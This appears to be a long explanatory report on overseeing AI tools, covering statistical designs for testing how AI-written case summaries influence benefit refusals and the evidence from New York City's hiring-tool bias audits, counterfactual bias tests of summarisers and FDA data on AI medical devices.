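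Records of how officers work are more informative. Suppose officers used to open the medical letters before 80% of refusals and now open them before 50%. More refusals now depend on the summary alone, though the office doesn't yet know whether any decision has changed. Experts at Rao and colleagues' workshops thought that organisations make too little use of such data. They also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people have a reason to influence it. For example, an officer who knows that her manager counts opened letters can open them without reading them.

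### How many claims the comparison needs

Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims a year and refuses 20% of those without a summary and 23% of those with one. The measured influence is the difference, three percentage points. If every claim had a summary, the office would refuse 300 more claims a year than if none did.

The office would not see exactly 20% and 23%, because chance makes one group of claims a little stronger than the other. It therefore needs enough claims to distinguish a real difference from luck. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and want an 80% chance, called the *power* of the test, of detecting a difference of the size they care about. The guide by Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, gives the standard formula for two equal groups,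 and *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* gives a version for unequal ones. Leaving out the adjustment for grouped cases, it is:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ r] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here n is the number of claims without a summary, p₀ is the refusal rate without summaries and p₁ is the rate with them. The office decides r claims with a summary for each claim without one. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With an equal split, r is 1 and n is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1771) ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,940 claims in each group.

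| Share of claims without a summary | Claims without a summary | Claims with a summary | Total | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,940 | 2,940 | 5,880 | 7 months |
| 20% | 1,780 | 7,120 | 8,900 | 11 months |
| 10% | 1,565 | 14,085 | 15,650 | 19 months |

A 10% hold-out disturbs the office's work least, but after a year it would have only about a 61% chance of detecting the three-point difference, compared with about 95% for an equal split. If the first year's review of the small hold-out found no significant difference, a manager could easily conclude that the summaries were harmless.

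The small hold-out also exposes more people to the possible harm. By the time the hold-out had enough claims, the summaries would have caused about 420 extra refusals, compared with about 90 under the equal split. If the summaries helped claimants, the small hold-out would be better because it withholds them from fewer people. An office that doesn't know whether the summaries help or harm has good reason to start with an equal split and reduce the hold-out later.

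The convention of 80% power is also open to question. Naqvi and colleagues trace it to the judgement that a false alarm is about four times as serious as a missed effect. That may suit academic research, but a benefits office that misses an effect may wrongly refuse hundreds of people. Raising the power to 90% would take about 7,870 claims with an equal split, or a little over nine months.

Detecting an effect is also easier than measuring it precisely. With 2,940 claims in each group, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so if the observed difference were three points, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about one to five. The office would know that the summaries lead to more refusals, but not whether they affect 100 people a year or 500.

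### When the summaries affect only some claimants

Suppose the summaries raise the refusal rate from 20% to 23% for claimants with a mental illness, who make up a tenth of all claimants, and leave it unchanged for everyone else. The overall rate then rises by only 0.3 percentage points, and the office would need about 560,000 claims, or 56 years of work, to detect the change. If it analysed the affected group separately, it would need 5,880 claims from that group, which would take almost six years.

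A larger effect is much easier to detect, but only if the office analyzes the group separately. If the group's refusal rate rose from 20% to 30%, a separate analysis would need about 580 of the group's claims, which an equal split would provide in seven months. The overall refusal rate would rise by only one percentage point, which would take about five years to detect.

It is better for the office to choose in advance two or three groups to test, based on evidence such as Rickman's findings on gender, than to test every group it can think of. If it tested ten groups separately at the 5% level, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Using a stricter level of 0.5% for each group would lower that chance but require about 70% more claims.

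The office can also group claims by what the summary emphasises. To do this, it has the software write a summary for every claim and saves those for the hold-out without showing them to anyone. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* advises this kind of silent deployment for recommendations. Suppose 30% of all summaries open with something unfavourable, such as a missed appointment, and officers refuse 28% of those claims when they can't see the summary and 36% when they can. The office would need about 3,500 claims in total, or just over four months' work, to detect this difference, which would be direct evidence that the order of the facts affects decisions.

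### Officers who adapt to the tool

The calculations so far assume that each decision is independent, but officers can carry habits from claims with summaries into claims without them. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials reviewed in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* dealt with this problem.

That paper splits the effect of a tool into parts. The *immediate effect* is the effect of using the tool for the first time, and the *habituation effect* is what repeated use adds. For example, summaries might raise an officer's refusal rate by one percentage point in her first week and by another two after she has stopped opening the files. The *skilling effect* is the change in a user's unaided decisions after they have got used to the tool, as may have happened to the Polish doctors who performed colonoscopies.

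An equal split may also understate the influence the tool would have if it were used in every case. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that people like to be consistent, so a judge who sees a risk score in only half of her cases may largely ignore it, though she might rely on it if she saw it every time. Their mathematical models and a simulation using data from Dane County show that the problem could arise, but not how large it usually is.

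One of the models in the paper on repeated exposure indicates how large the error could be. Suppose a tool's recommendations are right 90% of the time, and constant use makes people ten percentage points more likely to follow them. A long trial that showed the recommendation in a random half of cases would understate the tool's effect on accuracy by four points. Showing it in nine cases out of ten would reduce the error to 0.8 points. This is the best argument for a small hold-out, although the model covers recommendations and the numbers may differ for summaries.

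The paper's solution is to randomise decision-makers instead of cases. Some officers would always have the tool, some would never have it, and the rest would start or stop using it on different dates. In the paper's simulations of growing automation bias, this design needed about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising cases, even when adaptation was strong. A national agency could run a study that large, but most local offices could not.

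Officers also talk to one another, so unless the office randomises whole teams, habits can spread to colleagues who don't see summaries. But claims decided by the same officer resemble one another, so each adds less information when an office randomises officers or teams. Naqvi and colleagues give the correction as 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of claims per officer and ICC is the share of variation in decisions due to differences between officers. With 200 claims per officer and an ICC of 0.01, the office would need three times as many claims, or about 17,600. With only 50 officers, it could never collect enough information this way unless it also adjusted for each officer's earlier refusal rate.

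The practical choice for an ordinary office is therefore to randomise claims within each officer's workload and to compare unaided decisions with records from before the launch to see whether they have changed.

### The problem with checking every month

An office is unlikely to wait seven months before looking at the results, and it shouldn't, because a large effect could do a lot of damage in that time. But each additional look increases the risk of finding a statistically significant difference by chance. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly this risk grows when researchers repeatedly test accumulating results, and how strict each test must be to keep the overall risk at 5%.

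| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm if each test uses the 5% level | Level for each test that keeps the overall risk at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 13% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Testing each month's claims separately would be worse. If the summaries have no effect, ten separate tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. If the summaries raise refusals by three points, each monthly test has only about an 18% chance of detecting the increase.

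Pocock's correction is easy to use, but the office must decide in advance how many times it will test. If no early test gives a clear result, the office also needs more claims; with four tests, the maximum rises by about 20%, from 5,880 claims to roughly 7,070. Pocock also advised keeping interim results somewhat secret. An officer who hears that the summaries seem to raise refusals may start granting more claims, which would spoil the comparison.

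Another method, named after O'Brien and Fleming, uses very strict limits at first and relaxes them later. With five evenly spaced tests, the last one has a limit of about 4%, according to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*. This method needs few extra cases. In an example in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, one early look raised a study's maximum size by 0.4% to 3.8%. But the method is slow to react to early signs of harm, so Pocock's limits probably suit a benefits office better. If the tests are unevenly spaced, the office can use a more flexible version called *alpha spending*, which sets each limit according to how much of the data has arrived.

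Some newer methods let researchers check results as often as they like. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that someone who keeps running ordinary tests until one is significant will eventually get a significant result, even if there is no effect. It describes p-values that remain valid whenever the user stops. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates checking results after every ten respondents. Ordinary tests produced far too many false alarms, while the anytime-valid tests kept the false alarm rate below 5%.

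*Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of these methods that Adobe built into its commercial software and tried on thousands of real experiments. Methods that allow unlimited checks of the results have a wider margin of error, so the office would usually wait longer for a firm result. For an office with one part-time analyst, four planned tests are probably easier to carry out and to explain to managers.

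### Outcomes that the office never sees

To find out whether the extra refusals were mistakes, the office has to know which of the people it refused were entitled to the payment, and it rarely does. Suppose it refuses 2,300 claimants in a year, 460 of them appeal, and 276 win. If the tribunal's judgements are correct, at least 12% of the refusals were wrong. But the office doesn't know how many of the 1,840 people who didn't appeal were entitled to the payment. If all of them were, 92% of the refusals were wrong. The true figure is surely somewhere in between, but appeal figures alone can't narrow the range.

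This is the selective labels problem from the Dane County trial, and randomisation helps in the same way. The office can compare the number of grants that later reviews confirm as correct in two random groups of equal size, one with summaries and one without. The method's weakness is that the reviews may come a year or two after the decision.

A panel of experienced officers could provide an earlier answer. They would read the full files of a random sample of refusals from both groups, without seeing the original decision or any summary. The sample must also include some granted claims, because otherwise the panel would know that every claim had been refused. The panel can be wrong too, but it would be equally likely to be wrong about either group.

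Decisions based on a system's output can also distort the data that developers use to improve it. For example, a score may correctly identify a pregnant woman as being at high risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication, so her doctor treats her and she stays healthy. A model retrained on her record would learn that women like her are at low risk. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes retraining on a hold-out set of people whose care the score did not guide. It also shows how to choose the size of this set, since a larger one improves the next model but leaves more people without the benefit of the current one.

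A summariser could create a similar loop. If summaries that open with missed appointments lead to more refusals, past decisions will make missed appointments look more important than they are. The problem would get worse if the provider trained the next version to stress whatever mattered in those decisions. The effect can also reach the hold-out group, because an earlier refusal becomes part of a person's file. The office should therefore assign people rather than claims to a group, and keep each person in the same group if they apply again.

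### When the office can't withhold the summary

An office may have good reasons not to withhold summaries. It may have lost the staff who used to read the files, or the summaries may draw attention to urgent cases. It can still learn something about the summaries' influence by other methods.

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A second officer reads the full file | The difference between decisions made from the summary and from the file | The second decision has no consequences, so she may decide differently |
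| Teams start using summaries on randomly chosen dates | The difference between teams with and without summaries | Works only during the introduction, and there are usually few teams |
| Officers receive one of two neutral summary styles at random | The effect of order, length or wording | Cannot detect an effect that both styles share |

A *second officer* is the best choice for most offices that already use summaries for every claim. She must not know the first officer's decision. The office should pick her at random from the same staff so that she is no stricter or more lenient on average. The comparison needs fewer claims because both officers decide the same ones. If they disagreed on 15% of claims, about 1,300 double readings would have an 80% chance of revealing a three-point difference in refusal rates. At 45 minutes per file, that would take nearly 1,000 hours. Two people who read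 the same file sometimes disagree anyway, so the office should compare the two methods' refusal rates rather than measure how often the officers disagree.

*Staggered introduction* gives some teams the summaries later than others, but every team eventually gets them. An office can use the method whenever it introduces a new version, which helps the many offices that will have missed their first chance. With only six or eight teams, however, one unusually strict team could determine the result.

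*Two summary styles* are the easiest option to justify, because every claimant gets a summary that the office considers fair. One style might begin with the medical evidence and the other list events by date. If refusal rates differ by three points, the office has measured a framing effect on real decisions. This test would need 5,880 claims, the same number as a comparison with no summary. Finding no difference would be less reassuring, because both styles might leave out the same medical letters.

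### Consent, privacy and cost

When benefit claims are randomly split between those with summaries and those without, an officer still decides every claim under the same rules, and the claimants without summaries get the service that everyone had before. Some people will object that this is an experiment on vulnerable people who haven't agreed to it. The objection has force, but giving everyone the summaries without a comparison is also a kind of experiment, and nobody learns anything from it. Deliberately one-sided summaries would be much harder to defend. They suit a laboratory, but in a benefits office they could affect payments that people need for rent.

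Asking each claimant for consent could make the comparison less reliable, because the people who agree may differ from those who don't. A claimant who depends on the office may also feel unable to refuse. It is probably better to tell all claimants about the comparison and let anyone ask for a decision without AI. The office would exclude those who ask from the analysis, except to check whether they differ from other claimants. An ethics committee should approve the plan first, though this can be slow. A participant in workshops held by Rao and colleagues complained that organisations can take months to approve even a study exempt from the usual rules on research with people.

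For each claim, the office should collect only the data needed for the comparison: the group, the summary, the software version, the documents opened, the decision and any appeal result. Replacing names with numbers is sensible but doesn't make the records anonymous, because times and details can still identify someone. The office should also promise officers in writing that managers won't use the logs to judge individual performance. Otherwise, officers may change how they work.

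The main drawback of the random split is losing the time that the summaries would have saved. If a summary saves 15 minutes, withholding summaries from half of 5,880 claims would lose about 735 hours. But the office should first check that figure, since the doctors at the Stanford-run hospital greatly overestimated how much time they saved. The random split would measure the time saved as well as the refusals.

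### A monitoring plan for the benefits office

For three months before the launch, the office records its refusal rate, the time officers spend on each claim and how often they open the medical evidence. It then gives summaries to a random half of claimants and tests the difference in refusals after about every 1,770 claims, four times in all. At 10,000 claims a year, the four tests take eight and a half months.

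| Measure | When | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and important omissions in 200 random summaries | Monthly | 10 or more faulty summaries | Report the faults to the provider and stop using summaries for the types of claim affected |
| Refusals in which the officer opened the medical evidence | Monthly | 10 percentage points below the level before launch | Make officers open the evidence before they can refuse |
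| Difference in refusals between the two groups | Four times during the split | A p-value below 1.8% | Stop showing summaries in new claims and have a panel read refused claims |
| Difference in refusals for two groups of claimants chosen in advance | At the end of the split | A p-value below 2.5% for either group | Stop using summaries for that group until the provider has changed them |
| Successful appeals per 100 refusals, with and without summaries | Every six months | 5 more with summaries than without | Have the panel read a sample of similar refusals |
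| Changes to the model, its instructions or the summary format | At every update | Different facts or a different order in summaries of 50 old files | Start a new random split |

The threshold of ten faulty summaries is based on the assumption that about four in 200 are normally faulty. At that rate, chance alone would produce ten or more in fewer than one month in a hundred. The other thresholds depend partly on what the office thinks is worth acting on, so it should write down its reasons for them before it sees any results. Differences in either direction count, because summaries that lead officers to grant weak claims are also a problem.

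One named person should be responsible for the plan. The head of decision quality would be suitable, but the manager who has to meet the processing targets would not, because they would have a reason to keep the summaries. The person responsible needs written authority to switch the summaries off without asking anyone else. A separate analyst should run the tests and withhold the interim results from the officers.

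If the difference in refusals crosses the threshold on the last test, the office will have refused about 810 people whose files had summaries, roughly 105 more than it would have refused without them. The office can't tell from the statistics which refusals were the extra ones, so the panel should start by reviewing a sample of the 810 files. If the panel finds that many refusals were wrong, the office should reread all 810. If it finds that the extra refusals were correct, the summaries may have helped officers notice something they used to miss, and the office can bring the summaries back.

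If no test crosses the threshold, the office should check the margin of error before it changes the equal split. A difference of half a point, with a margin of about two points, makes a true difference of three points unlikely. The office can then give summaries to 90% of claimants and keep the rest as a permanent hold-out. If the margin still includes a three-point difference, the office should continue the equal split.

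Frequent updates are the most serious practical threat to this plan. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about an AI system may become invalid when its model, instructions or workflow changes. If the provider releases an important update every three months, the office has only 2,500 claims for each version. That is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 4.7 points, but not one of three points. The office's contract should therefore let it keep the same version until the split is finished, except for urgent security fixes.

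Small offices have the same difficulty because they decide few claims. One that decides 1,000 a year would need almost six years to complete even the basic comparison. It could instead pool its results with those of other offices that use the same version, with each office randomising its own claims. The provider knows which offices those are, so it is best placed to organise this.

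## Audits and surveys of whether oversight works

New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, and employers must publish the results, so outsiders can try to check compliance. Researchers found published audits for only a small share of employers, and state auditors found many possible violations that the city had missed. In medicine, US regulators have allowed more than a thousand AI devices onto the market, but very few of these devices have public evidence on patient outcomes.

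### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 covers software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score, tag, ranking or recommendation, if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. The city's rule, reproduced in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

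If an employer gives a CV-scoring tool 40% of the weight in its decisions, and interviews and experience 30% each, the law applies. If a second employer gives the same score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each, the law doesn't apply, although the score could still decide a close contest. Software that writes three-line CV summaries would probably fall outside the law at both companies, because a summary is neither a prediction nor a classification.

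An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines go up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

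The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. Other American anti-discrimination rules treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*.

The audit also doesn't measure the tool's influence on decisions. Suppose a benefits office grants 70% of claims from both men and women. After it introduces a summariser, it still grants 70% of men's claims but only 63% of women's. An audit of this kind would produce an impact ratio of 0.9, which is above 0.8, without showing that the gap is new.

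### How employers' own judgement hides non-compliance

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the audits and notices of 391 employers, as job applicants might. Five months after the law took effect, the students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The researchers found no audit for 95% of the employers, but they couldn't tell how many of those employers were breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool, or may give its score too little weight for the law to apply. It may have put the audit on an obscure page, or it may have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

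The problem arises because employers decide whether their own tools are covered. The law offers no formal way to challenge that decision, and job applicants can't see how much weight a recruiter gave a score. A provider that claims an exemption under the EU's AI Act at least has to write down its reasons, and an authority can request them.

Employers also have a financial reason to interpret the law narrowly. The researchers estimate that a year of daily violations would cost at most $547,500, while a discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit might help someone bring one. If employers with poor results tend to decide that the law doesn't cover them, the published results will look better than those for all the tools in use. This may partly explain why 96% of the 386 impact ratios the researchers collected were above 0.8, though the tools could also have been fair by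 that measure.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, which indicates a possible problem. This is consistent with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because each report contains many ratios and the few low ones can be spread over many reports.

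But a low ratio may be due to chance when a group is small. In the city's illustrative example, an employer selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. That avoids misleading numbers, but it could also mean nobody ever checks how the tool treats the smallest groups.

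Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditors didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 known Black applicants and 50% of the most selected group. The impact ratio is 0.9. If another 20 applicants of unknown race were all Black and the tool rejected every one, the true ratio would be 0.75. If it selected all 20, the ratio would be 1.08. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely all to belong to one group. If those applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, 28% of the ratios could have been that low.

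Some audits contained almost no information about the tool in real use. An auditor can use invented test data when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. Some auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random-number generator. Random scores will usually be about equal across large groups, whatever the real tool does. Audits based on real applicants can also pool data from several employers, so the report on a company's website may include few or none of that company's own candidates.

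In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the auditing firm Eticas.ai list data reliability, demographic coverage and the choice of metrics among the difficulties they met while building software to audit AI hiring systems for bias.

### The State Comptroller checks the city

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

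The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances. Nobody has ruled on these cases, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline judgements. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

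Complaints were an equally poor guide, because 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. In June 2025, during the period under review, the department's commissioner told the city council that it had not received a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). That may have been due more to calls not getting through than to employers' compliance. She also said that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. An agency in that position is unlikely to spot a flawed statistical audit.

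The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) also describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The city has a new mayor too, so the audit may be only part of the reason for these changes. It is not yet clear whether they will lead to better audits of hiring tools.

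The Comptroller has found similar weaknesses in how government agencies oversee their own AI. In a 2023 audit, the Comptroller concluded that New York City had no effective framework for governing its AI, according to City & State (2023). In a later audit of state agencies, covering January 2019 to November 2024, the Comptroller found too little central guidance and oversight of AI systems, Government Technology reports. Agencies used these systems to monitor prisoners' phone calls and look for fraudulent driving-licence applications, among other things. In another audit of the city, the Comptroller found that the city still relied on agencies to report which AI tools they used, according to City & State (2026).

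The city replied that its latest yearly report documented a record number of tools. That could mean agencies had become more honest, had bought more software, or both. A self-reported list has the same weakness as the hiring law, because an agency that doesn't regard its summariser as an algorithmic tool won't list it. All four audits come from one office in one state, so they are weak evidence about governments elsewhere.

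### Audits that change one detail

An auditor can avoid much of the missing-data problem by changing one detail in a real record, such as the person's sex, and comparing the outputs for the two versions. If nothing else changed, any consistent difference must come from that detail. This method suits summaries better than an impact ratio does because it works on text as well as decisions.

Rickman's London School of Economics study of 617 care records illustrates the work involved. He used Llama 3 to correct each record's spelling and write a version with the sex reversed. He then excluded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length. Four models, two of them from 2019, summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

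The differences in Gemma's summaries were consistent, though often small in total. Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms for men than for women with the same records, and 8% more mental-health terms. The gap was much larger for particular words, such as "disabled", which it used 18 times for men and once for women. It described one man as having "no care package and poor mobility", and the woman with the same record as "independent and able to maintain her personal care". The older models more often included different facts for men and women. In one case, Meta's BART included a sentence about "unwise decisions" only in the woman's summary.

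The choice of measuring tool also mattered. Rickman tried three programs that rate how positive a text is, and dropped one because it rated the male and female versions of the original records differently. An auditor who had used only that program might have attributed its bias to the summariser. The other two programs rated Gemma's summaries more negative for men, but their ratings were otherwise almost unrelated to each other, so the word counts are stronger evidence than the tone scores.

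It also isn't obvious which sex a negative summary harms. A more negative description would probably hurt a job applicant, but councils allocate social care according to need, so someone described as "unable" to cope may get more help. Rickman is concerned that Gemma understates women's needs and that women could receive less care as a result.

That last step is an inference, because no care manager in the study read the summaries. Care managers also assess people in person, which should correct some false impressions, though Rickman thinks it's optimistic to expect that to correct all of them. A council could test this by randomly giving its staff one version or the other, as researchers have done with readers of other AI outputs.

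Swapping a detail has limits even as a test of the text. Rickman had to leave out records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions, where a person's sex might affect a summary most. He also left out texts longer than 500 words, while real care records can span decades. Llama 3 performed well, but Rickman had used it to prepare the texts, which might have improved its results. Other researchers found more gender bias in Llama 3 than in other models when summarising Wikipedia content, so a council can't assume that a model that passes a test on one kind of document will pass on another kind.

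*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, counted 16 studies that tested for gender bias, and 93.7% of them found it. Researchers may be less likely to publish tests that find no bias, so the true share is probably lower. The models and tasks also varied so much that the figure is a poor guide to bias in any one product.

### Public evidence on medical devices

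Dolin and colleagues report that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools have a surveillance plan, citing a 2024 review of reporting gaps by Muralidharan and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes what appears to be the same review, which covered 692 devices and used the summaries that manufacturers provide to the FDA. If it is the same review, 9% is the share of devices whose summaries mention a surveillance plan. Some manufacturers may monitor their products without saying so in the summary, and others may have a plan but never carry it out.

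Other reviews of these documents found similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 60 of 691 devices had a reported bias assessment. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 16.7% of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had a reported plan for how the manufacturer would handle future software changes.

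Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues published the most complete count in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). They looked for public evidence on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Public evidence | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A linked, registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial register | 12 | 0.9% |
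| A peer-reviewed publication from the trial | 12 | 0.9% |
| A trial mainly about patient outcomes, such as deaths or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or similar technical outcomes, and manufacturers sponsored 32 of them. Such measures are largely what the rules require. Manufacturers bring most devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product, which doesn't require a trial of their effect on patients.

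The title is a little too strong, because "tested" here covers only publicly documented tests. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through links in FDA documents, so they would miss unlinked trials and, as epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026) notes, work that manufacturers never disclosed. The FDA also does monitoring that isn't public. But even if the true share of devices with patient-outcome trials were twenty times higher, it would still be under 5%. None of these counts includes the summarising tools that avoid FDA review through the exemption for decision-support software.

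### What recalls reveal

Recalls are the clearest sign that someone found a problem in use and acted on it. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices by August 2024, typically about 15 months after authorisation. Manufacturers later recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. The two groups differed in other ways, and the evidence for a link was much less certain after adjustment.

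The most common problem among the 43 recalled devices was how people used them, which affected 12 devices. This category includes cases where staff didn't use the software as its manufacturer expected. Nobody can find such problems by testing the software alone, which supports the case for monitoring users as well as outputs.

A low recall rate doesn't mean the devices still on the market are safe. Recalls depend partly on reports to an FDA database that is better suited to recording broken equipment than biased software. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found much of the information in that database missing, vague or misleading. The database contained nothing about the most significant risks of AI devices, such as training data that doesn't represent the patients.

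### Who carries out the audit

Auditors differ in what they can see, whom they depend on and whether anyone has to listen to them.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own staff | Full access to decisions, often little access to a bought-in model | Low | Can change or stop the tool if managers agree |
| A firm that the organisation hires | Whatever the client and provider supply | Limited, because the client chooses and pays | None, unless the contract provides for it |
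| Researchers and journalists | Public documents, records requests and models they can run themselves | High | None, except through publicity |
| A public audit office | Records of the public bodies it audits | High | Usually limited to recommendations |
| A regulator | Documents that the law lets it demand | High, if it has its own experts | Can impose or seek fines and corrections |

New York's hiring law requires auditors to be independent. An auditor can't have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer still picks the auditor, and an auditor that fails its clients' tools may get little repeat business. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

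Most employers lease their software, and usually neither they nor the auditors they hire have direct access to the vendor's model or training data. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors could therefore disagree about the same tool in good faith, or dishonestly choose the data that make it look best.

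The benefits office's own staff are in the best position to find a framing effect, because they have the files, summaries and decisions in one place. But their managers bought the software, so it would make sense for the staff to collect the data and for an outsider to reanalyse a random sample, with the right to publish the result. In the Comptroller's review, auditors similarly repeated a check that the department had already done, and found that the first check was poor.

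### The objection that audits become paperwork

Critics worry about "audit washing", in which an organisation uses a weak audit to make a doubtful system look trustworthy. There is some evidence for this concern from New York. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, although the public version of the audit apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. A manager who reads such a statement might check the tool less carefully than if there had been no audit.

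It is also hard to find evidence that the yearly audits improved any tool. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023, but only 13 were followed by a new report in 2024. Some of the new reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the old ones. Few gave enough detail to show whether the tool had changed, so a better ratio in the second year could reflect a better tool, different applicants or a different choice of data.

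Even these audits had some value. The researchers could expose the missing data and random scores only because employers had to publish something. Several of the remedies they proposed would be easy to adopt: a central public register, a standard format, version numbers for the tools, and a ban on overwriting last year's report with this year's.

The best evidence that a review can change a system comes from Amsterdam, which shelved Smart Check because of the results of its live pilot. This was an internal review, the least independent kind, but unlike in a typical New York audit, officials had chosen the criteria in advance, they used the city's own current cases, and the people who saw the results could stop the project. The 43 device recalls also changed products, though manufacturers may have acted on complaints or faults rather than a formal audit.

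An audit therefore seems most likely to become mere paperwork when nobody has to act on a bad result. A city could require employers to explain any ratio below 0.8 and say what they will do about it. The rule wouldn't need to include an automatic ban, which would be unfair when the ratio depends on whether one more person out of 17 got an interview.

### What self-reported practice can't show

Surveys can cover far more organisations than auditors can visit. A health ministry could ask every hospital whether it checks its predictive models locally for accuracy and bias. The answers would at least identify hospitals that admit to doing nothing, but they would be a poor measure of how well the others check their models. A hospital that compared predictions with outcomes for 10,000 of its own patients and one that looked at fifty cases on the day the software arrived could both truthfully answer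 "yes".

Two experts on American hospitals give reason to doubt a survey in which most hospitals say that they check their AI tools. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, says that hospitals adopt AI tools faster than they can realistically evaluate them and that most can't run rigorous assessments, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025). Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, went further and said he didn't believe that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm used in patient care, as Medical Economics' *JAMA* (2025) reports. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, and Califf's is probably meant to provoke.

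Survey respondents may not know how oversight works in practice. A hospital's IT director may know that a committee approved a tool but not that the committee last met two years ago. Respondents also have an incentive to describe the official policy instead of the usual practice, especially if a regulator is asking. Hospitals with good procedures may be more willing to reply. Respondents can't report on software they don't think of as AI, which could easily include a summary button in the patient-records system.

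Even an honest and detailed survey answer shows only that a check took place. If a hospital checks every model each year and never finds a problem, its models may be excellent or its checks may be useless. A better survey would ask what the last check found, what the hospital changed as a result and whether it can send the report. The survey team could then visit a random sample of the hospitals that answered and repeat some of the checks.
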